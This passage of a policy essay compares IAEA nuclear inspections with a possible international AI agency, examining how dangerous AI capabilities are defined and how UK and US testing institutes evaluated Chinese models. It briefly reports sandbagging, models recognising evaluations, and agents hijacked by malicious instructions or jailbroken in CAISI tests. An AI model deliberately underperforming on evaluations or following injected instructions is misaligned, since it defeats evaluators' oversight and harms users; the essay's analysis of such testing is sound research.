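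There is also little evidence that the report caused the war. Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for striking. Rauf rejects the idea that the report was the basis for military action, although he understands why people connect the two. The attack came thirteen days after the report, which is too little time for a government to plan a bombing campaign.

Iran has a stronger case when it says that governments used the agency's work. The United States sponsored the resolution of 12 June and bombed Iran ten days later. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its attack to follow the finding and used the finding to justify it. A finding of non-compliance means only that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but many people will take it to mean that the state is building a bomb.

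Grossi said on television on 17 June that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that this came too late. The Secretariat had made a similar point in May, but by 17 June the Board's verdict had received far more attention. The agency could make its findings harder to misread by stating at the top of every report what the evidence does not show.

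The IAEA's Secretariat only reports, but its Board passes judgement, and the Board's members include governments that are parties to the dispute with Iran. The usual reply to Iran, that the agency only reports, therefore leaves out the Board. RUSI accepts that Iran's complaint about politics on the Board "may technically hold some water". Iran is wrong, however, to treat a political vote as proof that the inspectors lied. By suspending cooperation, it also prevented anyone from producing findings in its favor. In September, Trump said he was ready to strike another underground site near Natanz if it became a threat (LB.ua, 2026). Without inspections, governments would have to judge that threat largely from their own intelligence.

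### The states outside the treaty

Iran's broadest complaint is that the agency presses it about uranium while Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, faces no comparable inspections. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT. Their older agreements with the IAEA cover only particular plants and materials, so inspectors have no right to search the rest of their territory. Because Israel never signed a comprehensive agreement, the Board cannot find it in breach of one.

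Grossi answered the complaint in November 2026 by saying there would be a double standard if Israel belonged to the NPT and he treated it differently from Iran. Baghaei replied that Grossi was confusing legal status with impartiality. In a post reproduced in L'Antidiplomatico's *L'Iran accusa l'AIEA di doppi standard sul nucleare rispetto a Israele*, Baghaei recalled that NPT members had passed a resolution in 1995 calling on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and accept full safeguards.

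Grossi is right that Israel's reactor at Dimona is absent from his inspectors' reports because they have no legal authority to inspect it, not because they are biased. Baghaei is right that applying an unequal rule evenly does not make it fair. The treaty leaves a state that never joined in a more comfortable position than one that joined and then broke its promises. But Iran chose to join, and in return it received a legal claim to peaceful nuclear technology.

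Baghaei also complained that Grossi had said "I condemn" about violence at Zaporizhzhia, but had said only that nobody should attack nuclear facilities when the targets were Iranian. According to RUSI, Grossi repeatedly condemned attacks on nuclear sites in both countries. He has avoided blaming the attackers in either case. At Zaporizhzhia, he could say that his staff did not know who had launched a drone. His restraint over Iran was a diplomatic choice, because the United States and Israel had announced their strikes.

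Member governments have more freedom than the inspectors, and their record is less consistent. In 2009 the General Conference called on Israel to join the NPT by 49 votes to 45. The next year it rejected a similar resolution by 51 votes to 46. In 2008 the Board approved an agreement that limited inspections in India to the plants India chose to list as civilian, and exporting countries then lifted their ban on nuclear trade with India. As a Board member in 2005, India had voted to find Iran in non-compliance, although India had never accepted the kind of agreement that Iran had broken.

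An AI agency would have the same difficulty if a leading AI power refused to join. Its staff could treat every member alike and still publish a long list of members' failings and nothing about the state that stayed out. Readers might reasonably conclude that this state had a clean record. To prevent that, the agency could publish its findings with a list of the major developers it had no right to inspect.

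## Which value choices does defining a dangerous AI capability require?

Governments have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means in nuclear safeguards. An AI agency would have at least as much trouble defining "dangerous capability", meaning something an AI system can do that people judge able to cause or enable severe harm. The definition requires choices that evidence can inform but not settle. Whoever writes it has to decide which harms count, how severe they must be, and whether to weigh the benefits lost because of a restriction. They also have to choose a baseline for comparison, an assumption about who is using the system, a probability of harm that justifies action, and a tolerance for error.

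### Testing a model is not like weighing uranium

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure enrichment and detect traces of nuclear material. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent, because an evaluation can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong methods.

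Suppose a model fails a task in all 100 of the testers' attempts. A model with a 3% success rate would produce that result about 5% of the time, so the testers cannot confidently rule out a 3% success rate. At that rate, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers could make more attempts, but they would learn only about the method they had used, and someone with a better prompt might succeed far more often.

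AI evaluators can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, just as nuclear inspectors can't prove that no plutonium is missing. But inspectors can calculate roughly how much plutonium a plant could lose without their accounts showing it, while evaluators have no comparable figure for the capabilities they might miss.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, which can involve better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety rules appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers they are worried about. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Rost cites research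 in which models recognized evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, which makes sandbagging a realistic worry.

Testers can measure how scores rise as they put more effort into testing, but when to stop is a value choice, because they must weigh further delay and expense against the chance of finding something they have missed. In 2024 the UK's AI testing institute said evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

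### Computing power as a substitute

Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model much more easily than they can measure what the model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps (European Commission, *Article 51*).

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, both set their thresholds at 10^26 training operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. A treaty with the lowest threshold would cover models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power needed to fall under California's law.

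More computing power tends to produce a more capable model, but no experiment can show where to set the computing threshold for regulation. A lower threshold covers more models that might turn out to be dangerous, but it also burdens more developers of harmless models. California and New York also put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, though revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

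The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter thought the EU's threshold of 10^25 would soon be too low. They had written the rules for some 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the duties to apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models. Under such a rule, the duties can stop applying to a model once better ones overtake it, even though its capabilities have not changed. Someone who cares about the total danger to the public would prefer a fixed standard.

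A fixed computing-power threshold would become less reliable over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The EU AI Act therefore lets the Commission change the figure. The IAEA's eight-kilogram figure for plutonium differs because the material does not become more explosive over time.

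### Which harms count?

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign the EU's code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companies must identify any other risks themselves, drawing on a long list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment and economic security.

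California's law covers expert-level help with those four types of weapon, models that evade their developer's or user's control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It does not cover manipulation. New York's legislature has adopted nearly the same wording for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

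Both states exclude lawful activity of the federal government. There is a practical reason for this, since American states have little power over federal operations, but it means that whether a death counts can depend on who used the model. An international agency that adopted the same exemption would have to offer it to every member government, and could not then address the military uses that its members might fear most in one another.

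Critics object that lists like these leave out harm that AI already does. Rost describes a risk-scoring tool that American courts have used in sentencing. The news organization ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The tool is a simple statistical model that would fall far below any of the computing thresholds. Its harm also builds up over many court cases, while the California and New York laws count only harm from a single incident. Rost adds that the UK institute left bias and discrimination out of its scope, which he says raises questions about whose concerns the institute serves.

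An agency makes a value choice when it decides whether to spend its budget on a harm that is happening now or on a much larger one that may never happen. Researchers can measure how often a tool mislabels people and try to estimate how many people an engineered virus would kill, but they cannot determine from those numbers which harm the agency should spend its budget on.

Defenders of the shorter lists reply that governments and AI companies already agree on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They do agree, but this is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests, because the documents draw on one another. New York copied California. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the same four headings as the EU's code, but METR drew it mainly from a draft of that code. The code's drafters also took international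 approaches into account. Agreement between governments and companies is also little evidence of what the defendants in those court cases would have put first.

A better defense of the shorter lists is that other laws deal with discrimination. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most American state laws and proposals on AI concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. A body that tests for catastrophic risks can leave those problems to others without implying that they matter less. But this defense works only where such laws exist, and many members of an international agency might not have them.

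### How many deaths?

California calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. An earlier version of the state's bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's legislature also started with 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It then adopted California's lower figure, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

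OpenAI's threshold is much higher. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but would not reach OpenAI's threshold.

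Experts can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but they can't determine from expertise alone whether 50 deaths or 5,000 should trigger a duty. If 50 people and $1 billion are equally good reasons to act, then one person killed or badly hurt matters as much as $20 million of damage, a comparison legislators may not have intended. With a threshold of 100 people, the figure is $10 million. Legislators in both states lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 and kept the dollar figure the same, which doubled the weight of a person relative to property.

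The single-incident rule is another choice about severity. Ten separate attacks that each killed 49 people would leave 490 dead, but none would meet the 50-person test. New York has added that a fall in share prices does not count as damage, so an ordinary stock-market loss cannot count as a catastrophe.

### Compared with what, and in whose hands?

Someone who wants to build a weapon can already read textbooks and search the internet. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of doing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. They can measure the difference once they have a baseline, but first someone has to choose it:

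- California and New York exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model like the one in question. A company can point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot.
- Under the EU's code, a company can treat a new model as safe enough if it is no more capable than a suitable reference model. Models already on the market when the EU published the code can serve as references.
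- OpenAI's 2025 framework compares its models' help with biological threats to the tools that people had in 2021.

A baseline that includes other AI models rises as those models improve. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a harmful task, that each new model raises the share by two percentage points, and that regulators act when the share rises by at least five points. If they compare each model with the one before it, they will never act, even though 20% of novices can complete the task after five models. If they had kept the original 10% baseline, they would have acted on the third model.

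Companies have a fair argument for the moving baseline, since withholding a new model protects nobody and costs its maker money if a rival's model already gives the same help. The fixed baseline is better for judging how much danger the public faces in total. An agency that reports to governments probably needs to publish both comparisons, because a single company is responsible for the danger its model adds and governments have to deal with the total.

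A model that is harmless in a novice's hands can also be very useful to an expert, because the expert can ask better questions and correct errors the novice may not notice. OpenAI and Anthropic both separate these cases. OpenAI's High level for biology covers meaningful help for novices who want to create known threats, and its Critical level covers help for experts developing dangerous new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical training and known chemical or biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns stronger teams and novel weapons.

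Evaluators can test models with novices or experts, but someone else has to decide which group to worry about. The IAEA had a similar dispute over whose bomb-making skill to assume. There are many more novices, but a team of experts might do much more damage. Limiting the help models give experts also hinders legitimate work more than limiting help for novices, because the people who ask advanced questions about viruses include vaccine developers.

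### How likely, and which error is worse?

Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster, so a definition needs a probability threshold. New York's original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* considers this standard narrower than California's "foreseeable and material risk", which New York later adopted. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Most people would not call the attack probable, but many would call the risk material because the expected death toll is 100, so the wording could decide whether the law covers that model.

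Forecasters can try to estimate whether a risk is 1%, though they may disagree widely. Whether 1% is too high depends on how someone weighs a small chance of a very large loss. Neither state gives a number, and the EU's code leaves each company to define and justify what risk is acceptable.

Estimates can also be wrong, so a cautious regulator will act before the best estimate reaches the limit. The EU's code requires an "appropriate" safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, future improvements in the model and safeguards that fail, but it doesn't specify the margin's size. The code's opening principles include precaution, which favors a larger margin, and proportionality, which favors a smaller one. As with the decision rule for declaring danger, the right margin depends on how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm.

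Statisticians can say how often a given margin would produce each error. Righetti demands convincing evidence of danger, while Miotti and Wasil demand evidence of safety, and these standards imply very different margins.

### Do lost benefits count?

A false alarm can delay a useful medicine as well as cost a company money. The same ability is often both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can find mistakes in a virology experiment can help a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist.

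California's legislature wrote that regulation should balance AI's benefits against its risks, and named medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits. But its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention these benefits, so a model's potential to cure a disease doesn't affect whether it meets the definition. The EU's code encourages companies to reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which requires someone to decide how much of a reduction is undue.

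Economists and doctors can estimate what people would lose if an AI product were delayed. An agency could reasonably leave those estimates out of its definition of danger, so that a product's benefits don't make its weapons risk look smaller. It would then have to make clear that "dangerous" does not mean "not worth having". Otherwise, governments that hope AI will transform their hospitals would think the agency had considered only the risks.

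### The thresholds side by side

The table compares the main legal thresholds with the biological ones that OpenAI and Anthropic have set for themselves. OpenAI's are from April 2025.

| Threshold | What a model must do or exceed | Severity of harm | Who judges a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations in training | No figure | Presumed from the computing power, and the Commission can also designate a model |
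| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that each company defines | No figure | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus expert-level weapons help, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or loss of control | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The company |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, without lost share value | The company |
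| OpenAI High | Meaningful help for novices with known threats | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | The company |
| OpenAI Critical | Help for experts with novel threats, or doing the whole job without people | As for High | The company |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic training, known weapons | Catastrophic, no figure | The company |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Significant help for stronger teams, novel weapons | Far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | The company |

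The computing thresholds are the only ones a regulator could check the way an inspector checks a weight. The capabilities themselves are defined with adjectives such as "meaningful", "significant" and "expert-level". California and New York have set how many deaths make a catastrophe, but they require each large developer to define which capabilities could lead to one. So even under the new laws, the developers decide how much help from a model is too much.

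### One trial, several verdicts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received no instructions beyond the goals and safety training.

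The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). On individual tasks, the language-model group usually did a little better. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

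A regulator could apply several reasonable rules to that interval:

| Rule | What the interval must show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prove harm | All of it lies above 1 | Harm not proved, so release the model |
| Prove safety, with a limit of three times | All of it lies below 3 | Safety proved, so release the model |
| Prove safety, with a limit of two times | All of it lies below 2 | Safety not proved, so hold the model back |

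Every row uses the same data. Under a fourth rule, a regulator might hold back any model that is more likely than not to give some help. Hong and colleagues put that probability at 85.5% for this model, so the rule would hold it back too.

The result can look alarming or trivial depending on how it is reported. People with AI access were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks as people with the internet alone. Since 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded, that would mean about two more successes per hundred people. Whether that is a large increase depends on how many people would try and what they could do afterwards, which the trial did not study.

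Anyone who demands proof of harm should also ask whether the trial could have detected it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were far lower. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

The rule also affects what research gets done. If regulators must prove harm, a company is better off with a small trial that finds no harm. If the company must prove safety, it has a reason to pay for a trial large enough to give a narrow confidence interval.

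Hong and colleagues handled one value-laden choice well. They cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure before anyone knew which results belonged to which group, so the change could not favor a particular side.

Rules should not treat this trial as conclusive about today's systems. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. People might gain more with better models or more practice. Four in ten participants with language models never uploaded a picture for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder.

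### Who should set the limits?

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished a capability threshold, such as "can help a novice make a known weapon", from a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A risk threshold makes the value choice explicit, but the risk is hard to estimate. They advised companies to choose risk thresholds first, derive capability thresholds from them and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators were ultimately the most appropriate people to set risk thresholds.

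The laws that followed settled only some of these choices. California's legislature specified how severe the harm must be but described its acceptable probability with an adjective rather than a number. Large developers must publish how they define their capability thresholds, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company with a lax threshold can meet both requirements, but outsiders can at least compare its threshold with those of its competitors.

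Rost examined the voluntary commitments that companies made before such laws and rated their legitimacy as "failing" because the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves. This is one analyst's rating, and he presents his wider conclusions as hypotheses. But the conflict of interest is clear even without the rating, because a company that sets its own limit also decides when it must delay its own product.

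Letting companies do some of this work is practical because they know their models best and a legislature could not rewrite a virology test every few months. Some proposed treaties would give the job to governments instead. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet at least once a year to review a limit on computing power. Such meetings suit a limit expressed as one number, but diplomats would struggle to agree on what counts as "meaningful help" in a laboratory.

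California divides the work between technical officials and elected legislators. Each year from 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department's instructions do not mention the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion, so legislators still decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Neither group has to say how likely a catastrophe may become before a company must stop.

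## How have existing AI evaluators handled value choices?

Companies still set most of the limits on dangerous capabilities, but the British and American governments set up their own testing institutes soon after the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Unlike an international agency, neither institute has to satisfy a rival power. Both have still had to choose which harms to test for, and their governments have changed those choices more than once.

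### Renaming the institutes

Both bodies began as an "AI Safety Institute". In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI with the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. That was largely true for the staff who tested whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it was ministers, not testers, who decided to leave out bias.

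The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks but took on new tasks, such as looking for malign influence in foreign adversaries' AI systems and defending American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government and part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. Like the IAEA, CAISI therefore promotes the technology it tests, but it promotes American AI in particular.

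By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so the new name suggests that AI has reached that level, which the center's own tests have not established.

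The institutes' international network, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also changed its name. When it met in Seoul in July 2026, AISI called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. "Measurement" sounds more neutral than "safety", and governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can more easily join a group that measures it, although they still have to agree on what to measure.

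### Scoring DeepSeek's politics

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

Most of CAISI's comparisons of DeepSeek and American models concern performance and security. On software and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tried to hijack agents, which are models that act through software tools, by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get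 around a model's refusals, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI then asked the models questions about Chinese history and politics, 190 of them according to iHLS, and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American ones, but the absolute difference in English was small. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models.

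This can reasonably be called a technical finding, because CAISI put the same questions to every model and many of the answers can be checked. One DeepSeek model's answer to researchers was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. That answer is false regardless of one's view of the Chinese government, and a school choosing a chatbot would want to know about it.

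The argument against CAISI's neutrality concerns its choice of questions. CAISI looked only for the Chinese government's talking points, so a model that repeated every official American claim could have scored perfectly. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for tests of Chinese models' alignment with state narratives. The same plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risk, so the administration wanted less official attention to false claims in general and more to Chinese ones.

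The word "misleading" adds another judgement. A historian can usually tell whether a claim is inaccurate, but true statements can also mislead by leaving something out, and someone has to decide which omissions matter.

CAISI's individual results may all be correct, but its overall score doesn't measure political reliability in general. Applying the same rule to every model was impartial on its face, but the questions were about claims that Chinese models were far more likely to repeat. An international agency could try to be fairer by testing for the official claims of several governments. But it would then have to rule that some official claims of member governments on its own board were false, so it would probably do better to avoid the subject.

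Putting security and politics in one report also made them easy to blur. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a supporter who cited the models' weakness against attackers and their political answers together, as confirming a single warning. Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result is a sound reason not to trust those DeepSeek models with a company's email, but it isn't evidence about French or Canadian models. At the IAEA, a conclusion like Lutnick's would come from a government on the Board, whereas here it appeared in the testers' own press release.

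People also disagree about how much a model's politics matters. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the new model acknowledged the camps that the DeepSeek model had denied. Semafor thinks this undercuts one of Washington's main worries, that Chinese models will spread Chinese political ideas through the products built on them. This is one company's experiment with one pair of models, and it doesn't contradict CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's models but not models trained on their outputs. Still, it suggests that a correct score can be a poor guide to the harm people fear.

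### Later tests of Chinese models

In late 2025, CAISI repeated the political test with a larger set of questions on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The chart labels this "censorship", although repeating a claim is different from refusing to discuss it. The 2026 reports contain no political score.

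| Model tested | Published | Main comparison | Result in the model's favor | Political score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost and security | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Behind leading US models | Most capable Chinese model so far | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than a similar US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks | No |
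| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar to a US model of December 2025 | Never hijacked by publicly known attacks | No |
| Kimi K3 (tested with AISI) | July 2026 | Well behind on cyberattacks | Ahead of GLM-5.2 | No |

The fourth column suggests that CAISI's staff report what they find. In its 2025 release, CAISI stressed that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Seven months later, after Washington called such systems "adversary AI", CAISI reported that DeepSeek's new model was usually cheaper.

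The "8 months" needs more explanation, because it depends on which skills count. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model a capability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta), and assumes that the chance of success is:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

It then finds the values that best fit the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. The 199-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(199/400), or about three. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

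This formula gives each model one overall capability score. Yet V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and lost on both software benchmarks, the cyber benchmark and a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight to get a single number. Someone who cared only about mathematics would have ranked V4 Pro, the Chinese model, first, and no experiment could show that they had the wrong priorities. The lag in months also depends on which capabilities are counted. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched an American one from six months earlier in overall capability, but one from only four months earlier in cyber capability.

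DeepSeek had chosen different benchmarks, and on the ones in its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) replied that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. It also used two unpublished sets of problems, which a company cannot easily train for. Committing in advance stops an evaluator from adjusting the selection to get a verdict it likes, but it doesn't make the selection neutral.

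CAISI also made a choice in how it ran the models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, but it tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, including filters the companies add to the model. Z.ai's own service might have protections that CAISI didn't test, and CAISI warns that results there could differ. The method is defensible, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and an attacker would run it without the filters. It is better for measuring what an attacker could do with the model than for judging how careful Z.ai is.

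In all five reports, American models appear only for comparison. In late 2024, before it was renamed, the US institute had published joint tests with Britain of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. An international agency that devoted its reports to only one country's models would soon lose that country's cooperation, even if the reports were accurate.

### Agreement between rivals

Evaluators with different interests can still get the same answer. To check its set-up, CAISI reran tests for which DeepSeek and Z.ai had published their own scores, including GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. It reproduced the companies' results. A US government body and two Chinese companies thus agreed on how well the same models answered the same questions, even while CAISI and DeepSeek disputed how DeepSeek's V4 Pro compared with its American rivals. The agreement is a little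 weaker than it looks, because CAISI would have suspected an error in its own set-up if the scores had differed. But CAISI also accepted Z.ai's claim to have probably the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for coding, and rejected the claim that the model came close to Anthropic's newest.

Britain's AISI ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using short tasks for particular skills and simulated networks for longer attacks. It put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's figure of four months for GLM-5.2's cyber skills fits that range. Because the two institutes belong to allied governments that work together, their agreement would be less convincing to Beijing than to London.

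UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows both how much evaluators can measure and where they use judgement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

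Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it "is capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. That wording is reasonable, since ten attempts at a 10% success rate would give an attacker a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Other careful people might have written "usually fails". With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes chose wording that makes a missed danger less likely and a false alarm more likely, and they published the numbers so that readers could choose differently.

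Even a shared benchmark leaves some room for disagreement. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser test in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later. A law with a 23% threshold would have had to specify whose set-up counted.

### Who lets the testers in?

Anyone can test a Chinese model whose weights are public, but the leading American models are closed, so AISI can examine them before release only if the companies agree. In September 2026, AISI learned that the US government could also object.

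Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

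Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior official's explanation that these are American companies and that Washington does this with every new frontier model. The official added that if a new model can find flaws in software, the US government wants to protect its own systems before a foreign government gets the model.

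That reason is serious, but British officials suspected that the loss of Mythos 5.1 was part of a broader protectionist shift, according to the Financial Times report that ITPro cites. The request also came at an awkward time for Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week, offering AISI for a leading role in AI safety and his country as an "honest broker". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", and that earlier in the year his government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, a much wider restriction that affected customers as well as testers.

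The US government soon reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access to new models, according to Reuters's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

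AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, and its government is one of Washington's closest allies. If lobbying restored its access, an agency with Chinese and Russian members could expect a harder time getting access. A treaty for such an agency would therefore have to bind the home governments of AI companies as well as the companies. Similarly, under the NPT, the state itself accepts inspection and must make its power companies cooperate.

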